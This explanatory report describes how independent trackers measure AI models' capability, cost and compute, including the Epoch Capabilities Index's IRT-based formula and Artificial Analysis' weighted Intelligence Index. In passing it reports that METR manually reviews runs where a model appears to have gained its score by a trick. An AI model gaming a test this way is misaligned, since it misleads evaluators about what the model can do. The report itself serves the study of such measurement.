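# Independent tracking of AI models: how capability, cost and computing power are measured across developers

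## What the trackers do and the terms they use

AI trackers are organisations that publish comparable data on models from many AI companies and are independent of those companies. They include nonprofits, businesses and government bodies. Between them they record how well models do on tests, what they cost to use, how fast they answer and how much computing power was used to make them. Most of the models they track are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which take in text and often images and write text or computer code.

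Developers also publish test results, normally when they release a new model. These are called developer-reported scores, and the company that made the model chooses which tests to include. Epoch AI, a nonprofit tracker, says such scores "might be cherry-picked in order to make the model look better". The company also sets the test conditions, which can matter as much as the choice of tests. In October 2024 Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI gave the model the same questions 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not say which ones, because people who report scores often leave out the exact prompt and the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words).

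Many developers do not disclose how large their models are, what the training cost or how much computing power it took, and outsiders have few ways to find out. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe benchmark scores as a stand-in for abilities that customers cannot assess directly, and note that regulators also have to work from public signals.

### The main trackers

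Epoch AI, founded in 2021, mainly builds databases. Its best-known one covers more than 3,500 machine-learning models going back to 1950, and records their size, their training data and the computing power used to train them. Others cover chip sales, AI companies' revenue and staffing, and data centres, which Epoch AI tracks through satellite images and permits. It also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on a single capability scale fitted to their scores on dozens of tests.

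Artificial Analysis is a company that tests models and lists the results beside each model's price and speed. The current version of its main score, the Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of results from nine sets of tests. Arena, formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena, asks members of the public to compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one, then turns the votes into ratings.

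METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

The last two trackers are government bodies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the British science ministry. Both test selected models rather than every release, with national security in mind, and publish some of their findings.

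### Running tests and collecting results

A tracker can run a test itself or report someone else's result, and knowing which it did helps a reader judge how far to trust the number.

Artificial Analysis runs the tests in its index itself. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, every model gets the same style of prompt and the same scoring criteria. If a request to a model fails for technical reasons, the software retries it up to 30 times, and the company withholds results spoiled by persistent faults. METR also runs its own tests. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a new model on a small practice set, then launch six independent runs on each task of the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. Staff manually review any run in which the model appears to have got its score by a trick. The runs should take about a day, but because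 things break, the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit, both runs tests itself and collects scores from others. It runs GPQA Diamond and several other tests using Inspect, a free software package developed by the UK AI Security Institute, and visitors can read the models' full answers for most of them. Where a test would cost too much to run, Epoch AI takes scores from the official leaderboard (a public ranking of models by one score) or another primary source, and records where each score came from. For some older tests in the ECI, it uses the developers' own reports. Collecting scores gives Epoch AI far wider coverage than it could manage alone, but it acknowledges that it knows less about how those scores were produced.

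Collecting results from other organizations also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so a time horizon listed on both sites is still a single measurement.

### Benchmarks, scores and harnesses

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that testers give to many models. Some tasks are exam questions, such as the 1,000 in HLE-Diamond, one of the nine benchmarks in the Intelligence Index. Increasingly, the tasks are pieces of work, such as the 66 jobs in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which a model has to do by typing commands into a computer. An automatic check then tests whether each job is done.

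The score is usually the share of tasks that the model gets right, averaged over several attempts. It depends on the scoring rule as well as on the model. Random guessing on GPQA Diamond would score 25%, yet Epoch AI measured 15% for an older Chinese model, Yi-34B-Chat. The model often gave its answer in the wrong format, which earns no credit.

When the best models all score near the top of a benchmark, small differences between them mean little, and the benchmark is saturated. This can happen quickly, as it did with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of extremely hard mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026. Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, reached 88% within the year. Trackers respond by adding harder material.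 Artificial Analysis has rebuilt its index more than once. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November, and its title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as taking humans far longer than the old ones, and some of them as more open-ended.

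To do more than answer questions, a model needs supporting software called a harness (METR calls it a scaffold). The harness supplies the prompts and tools and limits how long the model may continue. In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office projects, Artificial Analysis gives each model a tool for running code, no internet connection and at most 500 turns. METR picks a harness for each model after the practice round and may choose a commercial product such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

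A second-hand example shows how much a harness can matter. A commenter in kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra* quoted OpenAI's own scorecard for ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. The scorecard listed the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%, with an estimate that it would get around 30% using the harness the commenter said OpenAI had used for its new model. If the quotation is accurate, a good part of the apparent jump between the two models came from the software around them.

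### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

Language models read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Developers charge by the token, normally at a higher price for output than for input. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which also uses tokens. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much of this work a model does. Higher effort tends to improve answers, but also to take longer and cost more.

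Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. If the developer lets anyone download them, the model is called open-weight, and outsiders can run it on their own machines. Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending requests to a service that the developer or a partner runs.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic done to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and multiplying two numbers is one such operation. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

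### What counts as "the model"

People speak of a model's score as if there were one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with five effort settings, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* has separate results for each:

| Effort setting | Intelligence Index | Minutes per task | Output tokens for the whole index (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 |
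| High | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 |
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 |

At max effort the model scores 57, well above the median of 44 for models in its price class. At low effort it scores just below the median. The default is medium, so someone who read about the 57 and used the model without changing the settings would be using the version that scored 52. Going from xhigh to max adds two points but doubles the time per task.

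A model's published score sometimes includes a second model's answers. Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 with a protective filter that certain requests trigger. When that happened, testers using the programming interface got a refusal and could either count the task as failed or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis saw this fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, so a small part of the published score for Fable 5 reflected Opus 4.8's performance. That score may be the right one for customers, who would meet the same filter, but measuring what Fable 5 can do by itself requires a different score.

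Dates matter as well, because a model can change while keeping its name. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Epoch AI tested had the same name as a version from earlier in 2024. METR (2026) published its findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they were based on observations from 23 September of an early snapshot of the model. They do not cover any changes Anthropic made after that snapshot.

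### One model in several records

GPT-6 Astra is a better example than its newer successor because more of the trackers' data is available for it. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down the model's ECI score from Epoch AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report how the model did on tasks from Epoch AI's own offices, such as graphic design and planning research projects, which they marked by the standards they apply to colleagues. The ApX model directory, which gathers results from other sources, lists the model's Arena ratings in its entry *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the developer-reported results.

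| Field | Entry for GPT-6 Astra | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 in, $50 out | Artificial Analysis |
| Average cost per index task, max effort | $6.24 | Artificial Analysis |
| ECI | 166 overall, 170 in mathematics, 164 in software engineering | Lee |
| Epoch AI's office tasks | 65% on average | Hong and colleagues |
| Arena, building websites | 1764 | ApX directory |
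| Arena, work as an agent | 1284 | ApX directory |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| Downloadable weights | None | Artificial Analysis |
| Number of parameters | Undisclosed | Artificial Analysis |
| Architecture | Undisclosed | ApX directory |

These numbers are on unrelated scales, so a 166 on one can't be compared with a 57 on another. The order of the models also changes from one record to the next. Lee ranks GPT-6 Astra first on the ECI, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The ApX directory lists GPT-6 Astra sixth in both Arena rankings.

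Scores also change over time. Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave it 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, with GPT-6 Astra tied for first place above it. Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale whenever new results come in, so a model's score can change even if its own test results don't. Artificial Analysis now gives GPT-6 Astra 57 at max effort, compared with 53 under an earlier version of the Intelligence Index. Anyone quoting a score should give the date and, where there is one, the version of the index.

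The blank fields mostly concern how OpenAI made the model. They affect other fields because when a developer does not state its training compute, Epoch AI tries to estimate it from the model's architecture and training data, or from the hardware and the length of the training run. Because the architecture is secret, the first method is hard to use. In September 2026, the month of GPT-6 Astra's release, the largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, which had been out for more than a year. Larger runs may well have taken place without leaving enough public information for an estimate.

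Time horizons may also be missing. METR does not promise to cover every model, and by the summer of 2026 it had listed GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as recent models without a figure. In May it had also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so it could not give precise figures for the strongest models even when it had tested them.

The record of GPT-6 Astra was current for about eleven weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November at a 20% lower price. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the newer model 5 points higher on that index, but no higher on Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents. Artificial Analysis now labels the September model, GPT-6 Astra, as deprecated and tests its performance every 18 hours instead of every 6.

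## How the Epoch Capabilities Index puts many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so tracking progress for longer requires several benchmarks, and their percentage scores can't be compared with each other. In Epoch AI's data on mathematics tests, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates an American high-school competition. GPT-5 scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME but 27% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, scored 54% on GSM8K.

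Mistral 7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but GPT-4 was tested on both the word problems and the competition problems. That overlap is enough to infer that the competition problems are much harder and that GPT-5 is far ahead of Mistral 7B. The ECI makes inferences of this kind for all models and benchmarks at once and expresses them as numbers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 of the 6,802 scores there would have been if every model had been tested on every benchmark.

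### The formula

Each model gets one number and each benchmark gets two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines them in this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope, a, determines how fast scores rise as capability increases. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. More capable models score above that and less capable ones below it, and the curve flattens as it nears 100% or 0%.

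Ho and colleagues chose this S-shaped curve for its simplicity. They started from the idea that a model's score rises roughly in a straight line with its capability, except where a benchmark is so hard that the model scores zero or so easy that it gets full marks. The S-curve rounds off the corners where the sloping line meets these two limits. A version with sharp corners fitted their data about equally well, so the exact shape is a convenience. Using a single number for capability is also a convenience, and they acknowledge that it is not literally true of AI models.

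The slope is easiest to understand by comparing two benchmarks that Epoch AI rates as equally difficult, at 145.4. In WeirdML, models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems, and in ARC-AGI they solve abstract visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
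| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 on the index sharply, but it distinguishes poorly between models much above or below that level. WeirdML separates models near 145 less well but covers a much wider range. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* compares benchmarks to measuring instruments. In this comparison, a benchmark's difficulty is the level at which it is most sensitive, and its slope determines how wide a range it covers.

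### Comparing two models that share no test

The formula also works backwards. Given a score p, written as a fraction, the capability that would produce it is:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

Suppose one model has been scored only on ARC-AGI, at 72%, and another only on WeirdML, at 39%. For the first model, 0.72 divided by 0.28 is 2.57, whose natural logarithm is 0.94. Dividing by ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 gives 4.5, so the model is 4.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty, at about 150. For the second, 0.39 divided by 0.61 is 0.64, whose natural logarithm is −0.45. Dividing by WeirdML's slope of 0.08 gives −5.6, so the model is 5.6 points below that benchmark's difficulty, at about 140.

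The two models are therefore about ten points apart on the index, though no one has given them the same test. The formula also predicts that the first would score about 59% on WeirdML and the second about 25% on ARC-AGI. Comparing raw percentages across the two tests would be misleading, because 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML correspond to the same capability.

An estimate based on a single score is unreliable, and how unreliable depends on the slope. If luck had raised the WeirdML score by 5 percentage points, the second model's estimate would have risen by 2.6 ECI points. The same increase on ARC-AGI would have raised the first model's estimate by 1.3. The problem is far worse near the ends of the curve, including when a benchmark is saturated and models score close to 100%. On ARC-AGI, a score of 97% gives an estimate of 162 and a score of 99% gives 167, so a couple of mislabelled answers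 could decide which of two models looks much better.

Epoch AI calls the scale linear, and the same arithmetic shows one sense in which it is. Five extra ECI points multiply a model's odds on ARC-AGI (the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones) by about 2.9, wherever on the scale the model starts. In that sense, a rise from 100 to 110 equals a rise from 140 to 150, though the two may not be equally useful or equally hard to achieve. Epoch AI describes the absolute values as meaningless by themselves and recommends comparing models with one another. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

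### What the index borrows from exams

The formula comes from item response theory (IRT), which predates language models and which education researchers use to compare students who sat different exams. A mark of 70% depends on both the student's ability and the exam's difficulty, so IRT estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science* notes that average accuracy on a dataset explains little about why a model succeeds or how far its abilities extend, and points to IRT as psychology's answer to a similar problem. A commenter on *A benchmark is a sensor* identified the ECI formula as IRT's two-parameter model, in which the slope is called discrimination.

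In ordinary IRT, an item is a single question and the data are right and wrong answers, but the ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item. For MMLU, a test of general knowledge with about 16,000 questions, the only input is each model's average score. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to ordinary IRT. It uses the two-parameter model to estimate the difficulty of individual tasks from AI models' results, then links those difficulties to the time people take to complete the tasks.

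Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks have no more detailed published results, and they wanted to include as wide a range of tests as possible. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately would roughly double its influence on the index, even though the answers were the same. How much a subject counts therefore depends partly on how many separate benchmarks exist for it. The paper's own set probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning.

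### Which scores go in

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Overview* gave the number of benchmarks as 41. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It also keeps some old, easy ones, which can't separate today's leading models but can separate older and weaker ones. Without them, there would be little data to support the lower part of the scale.

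Ho and colleagues left out results that models achieved with harnesses built to do well on one benchmark. Many teams have written such software for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. Including these results would make models look more capable than they generally are. The results would also do little to connect benchmarks, because hardly anyone runs the same model and harness on other tests. When a model had several results on the same benchmark under different settings, the researchers used the highest, so the paper's capability values describe models at their best settings.

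A harder problem is that developers tend to publish their best results. To reduce this bias, Epoch AI combines developers' reports with its own test runs and results from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not they are favorable. When a model has many of these independent results, one favorable score from its developer should change its estimate only a little. When it has few, that score can change the estimate more.

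Developers can also train a model to do well on particular benchmarks, which inflates its score even in independent tests. Ho and colleagues looked for this by dividing recent benchmarks into those on which at least one leading developer had published a result and those on which none had. They then estimated every model's capability separately from each group. The estimates were slightly higher from the benchmarks that developers report, by about a ninth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Random divisions often produced differences as large, so the result was not statistically significant.

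This result is only mildly reassuring, because the test used 19 benchmarks, too few to detect a small effect reliably, and a developer having once reported a score is a crude sign that it trained for that benchmark. Epoch AI now says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the leading closed models than they are.

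The index leaves out Elo-style ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons. In WebDev Arena, for example, people compare websites that models have built. The index's formula requires scores between 0 and 1, but Elo-style ratings have no fixed minimum or maximum.

Finally, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalisation to a common range. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0 and 1. Under the rule in the 2025 paper, a model needed results on at least four benchmarks, but the scores could fall anywhere in the range. A model could therefore qualify with four scores near zero, which would show that it was weak but not how weak. The separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity have their own entry rules.

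### Fitting the scale

In the worked example, the difficulties and slopes were already known, but in practice Epoch AI has to estimate them together with the capabilities from the table of scores alone. It does not use a model's release date, developer or training compute, so being new does not in itself raise a model's estimated capability.

No set of values will reproduce every score exactly, because results vary by chance, testers use different harnesses, and some models are unusually good at one kind of task. Epoch AI treats all of this as noise around the expected score. It describes the noise with a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1, so the statistical model never predicts a score below 0% or above 100%. The distribution also excludes exactly 0 and 1, so Epoch AI first changes those scores to 0.001 and 0.999.

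The amount of noise is greatest in the middle of the range and shrinks towards the ends:

standard deviation = 2s × √(m(1 − m))

Here m is the expected score and s is the benchmark's own noise level. On a benchmark with s = 0.1, a model expected to score 50% will typically land within 10 percentage points of that. The range narrows to 6 points for an expected score of 90% and 2 points for 99%. A 5-point miss is therefore unremarkable when the expected score is near 50%, but quite informative when it is near 100%. Epoch AI estimates s separately for each benchmark, and results on noisy benchmarks have less influence on the capability estimates than results on consistent ones.

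Epoch AI fits the model using Bayesian methods. It starts by treating all values across a wide range as roughly equally likely for capabilities and difficulties. For slopes and noise levels, it assumes that benchmarks are similar to some degree and estimates from the data how much they vary. A benchmark with few results therefore gets a slope close to the typical one unless those results clearly support a different value.

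A program then draws thousands of combinations of values, favouring those that explain the scores well. Each draw includes a capability for every model and a difficulty, slope and noise level for every benchmark. Epoch AI normally runs four sequences of 1,000 draws and accepts the result only if the four agree closely. A model's published ECI is the average of its values over all the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values.

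The interval covers only uncertainty within this statistical model, not the possibility that a different selection of benchmarks would have favoured different AI models or that the S-curve is the wrong shape.

### Two fixed points

Someone has to choose two fixed points for the scale, as with temperature, because the scores don't determine where it begins or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, because only the difference C − D enters the formula. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves them unchanged.

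Epoch AI chose two models. In every draw it stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C<sub>Sonnet</sub>) / (C<sub>GPT-5</sub> − C<sub>Sonnet</sub>)

The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues used a different scale, but its estimates can be converted to ECI points. It put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81, OpenAI's o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at high effort at 2.65. The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the 0.84 units between them equal 20 points, or about 23.8 points per unit. o3 is 0.70 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which converts to an ECI score of 146.7. Epoch AI's own table of September 2026 lists o3 at 147.1.

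The two anchor models have the same values in every draw, so their credible intervals have no width. This does not mean that Epoch AI knows their abilities exactly. Any uncertainty about GPT-5 is included in the other models' intervals, which describe where those models stand relative to the anchors.

Intervals tend to be wider for models further from the anchors. In the September table, GPT-5.1, which scores almost the same as GPT-5, has an interval about 2 points wide. Claude Fable 5, about 12 points above GPT-5, has an interval more than 6 points wide, and LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model from early 2023, has one 18 points wide. Distance is only part of the reason, since Epoch AI also has fewer results for many older and smaller models. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI staff said they prioritize testing the leading models.

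### How the first version differed

The formula has stayed the same since the 2025 paper, but the way of fitting it has changed. In that paper, Ho and colleagues used least squares. Their program started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to minimize the total squared difference between predicted and actual scores. A mild penalty discouraged extreme values. The calculation took a few seconds. They fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

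Ordinary least squares gives a 5-point miss the same weight whether the expected score was 50% or 99%, and it doesn't account for some benchmarks being noisier than others. It also produces a single best estimate without probabilities. The paper's error bars show how far one estimate could move before the overall fit became 5% worse, and that range can't easily be converted into a probability that the estimate is right. The Bayesian version addresses all three problems but requires much more computation.

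The simpler method still fit the scores fairly well, accounting for about 86% of their variation, though this is partly because it could adjust 253 values to fit 1,324 scores. Changing the anchor benchmark made little difference to the estimates. Requiring fewer benchmarks per model gave similar results overall but put more models in implausible places. When Ho and colleagues dropped random selections of benchmarks and refitted the scale 100 times, the typical pace of improvement barely changed. These checks support the broad shape of the scale more than the exact position of any one model.

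### Why new benchmarks look too hard

The method has trouble estimating the difficulty of a benchmark on which every model does badly. Suppose the best model has a score of 150 on the index and gets 2% on the benchmark. The formula puts the benchmark's difficulty at about 169 if it has ARC-AGI's slope, and about 199 if it has WeirdML's. A few scores near zero can't show which slope is right, because the curve is almost flat there in both cases.

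Ho and colleagues think that their estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks were probably too high for this reason. Using these estimates to forecast progress could therefore be misleading. A benchmark that appears to be 50 points above the best model may seem years from being solved, when it may be only 20 points above. Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose sharply during 2026, which shows how quickly such a gap can narrow.

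Bayesian fitting can't supply the missing information, but it should at least give such a benchmark a wide range of possible difficulties. The range narrows once some models solve a fair share of the tasks.

### Why old scores move

Each new result can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and therefore the estimated capability of every model tested on it. If a benchmark turns out to be easier than it first appeared, good scores on it become weaker evidence of capability, including scores from years ago. The anchors can also cause changes. GPT-5 is fixed at 150, so if new evidence suggests that it is weaker than Epoch AI thought, the other models' scores have to change instead.

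Comparing an early edition of the index, with models up to September 2025, and the table of September 2026 gives an idea of the size of the changes:

| Model | Early edition | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.7 | 126.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 132.4 | 133.1 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 |

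Most of these models moved by about a point or less, but Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gained nearly 6. Epoch AI expects only slight shifts for models whose own data have not changed, so the most likely explanation is that it obtained new results for Kimi K2. Kimi K2 was below the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 in the early edition but is 3.5 points above it in the later table.

A trend line drawn from values that Epoch AI published at different times will mix real progress with revisions of this kind. Taking all the values from one edition avoids this problem.

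### Which differences at the top are real

In November 2026 the two models at the top of the index were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. The table that Epoch AI published from its data of 1 September shows how much uncertainty there is at this end of the scale. Its intervals came from the method that Epoch AI used before the Bayesian one, which refits the scale to 500 random resamplings of the data. These were the ten highest models:

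| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.9 | 156.4–161.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 155.6–159.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 |

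The first four models are within 1.4 points of one another, and each has an interval about 6 points wide, so the data do not establish their order. If the errors for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were independent, Fable 5's true score could be anywhere from almost 3 points below Sol's to nearly 6 points above it. The next three models are only 0.3 points apart and are also impossible to rank.

Larger gaps are stronger evidence that one model is ahead. Claude Fable 5's entire interval lies above that of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, which scored 156.4 with an interval of 154.6 to 158.3. Claude Fable 5 is also very likely ahead of Kimi K3 on this scale, because the gap is about 5 points and their intervals barely overlap. Overlapping intervals do not by themselves show that two models are equal.

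Some of the error in the scores is shared across models. If a resampling stretches the part of the scale above 150, the scores of all the leading models rise together, and the gaps between them change much less than the scores do. The difference between two models can therefore be more certain than their separate intervals suggest. Readers could check this with the code Epoch AI publishes for the index, by comparing the two models in each refit of the scale and counting how often each scores higher.

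Some intervals are also lopsided. Qwen3-Max, an Alibaba model from 2025, has a value of 143.8 and an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. Its central value suggests a middling model for its time, but the interval is also consistent with a much better one.

GPT-6 Astra came out too late for the September table. If its score was uncertain by roughly 3 points either way, as the leading models' scores were on 1 September, its 2-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 was too small to show which model was more capable. Lee also put it 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was stronger but still inconclusive evidence of a difference.

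## Rankings built from weighted averages and from users' votes

Epoch AI uses a statistical fit to set how much each benchmark counts towards the ECI, while Artificial Analysis chooses the weights for its Intelligence Index itself. Visitors to Arena's site write the requests and pick the better answers, so Arena has no fixed tests to weight. The Intelligence Index and Arena's ranking are simpler to calculate than the ECI, but they depend on choices that aren't visible in the final number.

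### How the Intelligence Index adds up

In version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, Artificial Analysis gives four categories 25% each and divides them among nine benchmarks:

| Category | Benchmark | Tasks | Attempts per task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 assignments in long office projects | 1 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflows in simulated business software | 1 | 5% |
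| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 questions about long professional documents | 5 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source software | 3 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 jobs at a command line | 3 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 research workflows at a command line | 3 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 research-level physics problems | 5 | 10% |
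| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 factual questions | 1 | 10% for accuracy, 5% for avoiding false answers |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 expert-level questions | 1 | 10% |

The index is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight, so a score of 60% on Terminal-Bench-Science adds 9 points. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and GPT-6 Astra had 57. Opus 5.5 was ahead on HLE-Diamond, by 68% to 64%, and behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, by 59% to 63%. Moving all of HLE-Diamond's weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would have cut Opus 5.5's lead on the index by 0.8 points, or most of it. No measurement can settle whether expert questions or research tasks deserve that weight. The gap of four percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science is also small, at fewer than three of the 70 tasks.

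The rules for awarding credit also affect index scores. On AutomationBench-AA, a model gets the share of a workflow's objectives that it completes, or zero if it breaks one of the workflow's safety rules. In September Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 68.5%, although the model completed every objective without a violation on only 41.6% of the workflows. Counting only those workflows would have reduced the benchmark's contribution from 3.4 index points to 2.1.

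GDP.pdf uses an all-or-nothing rule. Its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria in total, and an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion for its task. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about 35% of the tasks. The best score in October was 33%, so the model that earned it may still have met most of the criteria.

CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it also solved the other 30, its score on the full set would be 84%. Leaving out the easy problems helps distinguish strong models, but it also makes all of them look further from solving the full benchmark.

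### One benchmark in detail: AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase is Artificial Analysis' own benchmark. It has 91 tasks in four scenarios built by industry experts. Each scenario imitates a business project that lasts several weeks, with two to five tasks per week. The model has to produce finished documents from thousands of source files, including Slack exports, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and board papers.

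Each task in a project is a separate run, and the model doesn't see what it produced in earlier weeks. When a task builds on earlier work, every model may get the same reference version of that work. This keeps an early mistake from lowering later scores, but it also means the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model handles the consequences of its own mistakes.

All the models use Stirrup, Artificial Analysis' open-source harness, with the limits described earlier. A model ends its run by submitting files or by declaring the task impossible.

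Other AI models then grade the submission in two ways. In rubric grading, a judge decides whether one submission meets a specific criterion. In pairwise grading, a judge compares two models' submissions for the same task and picks the one with the better analysis or the more professional presentation. Ties are possible.

AI judges may favour work by their own model family, so Artificial Analysis uses panels of judges from three developers. The rubric panel consists of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The pairwise grading panel consists of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One judge from the panel makes each decision, rather than all three voting. The same judge handles a given rubric check for every model.

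The panels reduce favouritism but have other weaknesses. Several of the judges are older than the top-ranked models and may miss strengths or errors that a better judge would detect. Rubric judges also receive only the submission, not the source files. They are instructed to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, without confirming what the cited files contain. A wrong citation could therefore pass unless another rubric item covers the fact in question.

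Artificial Analysis calculates Elo-style ratings from the pairwise results. A model's rating rises when it beats another model, and rises more if that model is strong. The calculation accounts for some judges being less reliable than others. The company converts rubric results into artificial head-to-head matches, and a combined rating covers all three aspects of the work. It fixes the rating of GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000.

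Artificial Analysis then converts the rating into a score between 0 and 1:

benchmark score = (rating − 500) / 2000

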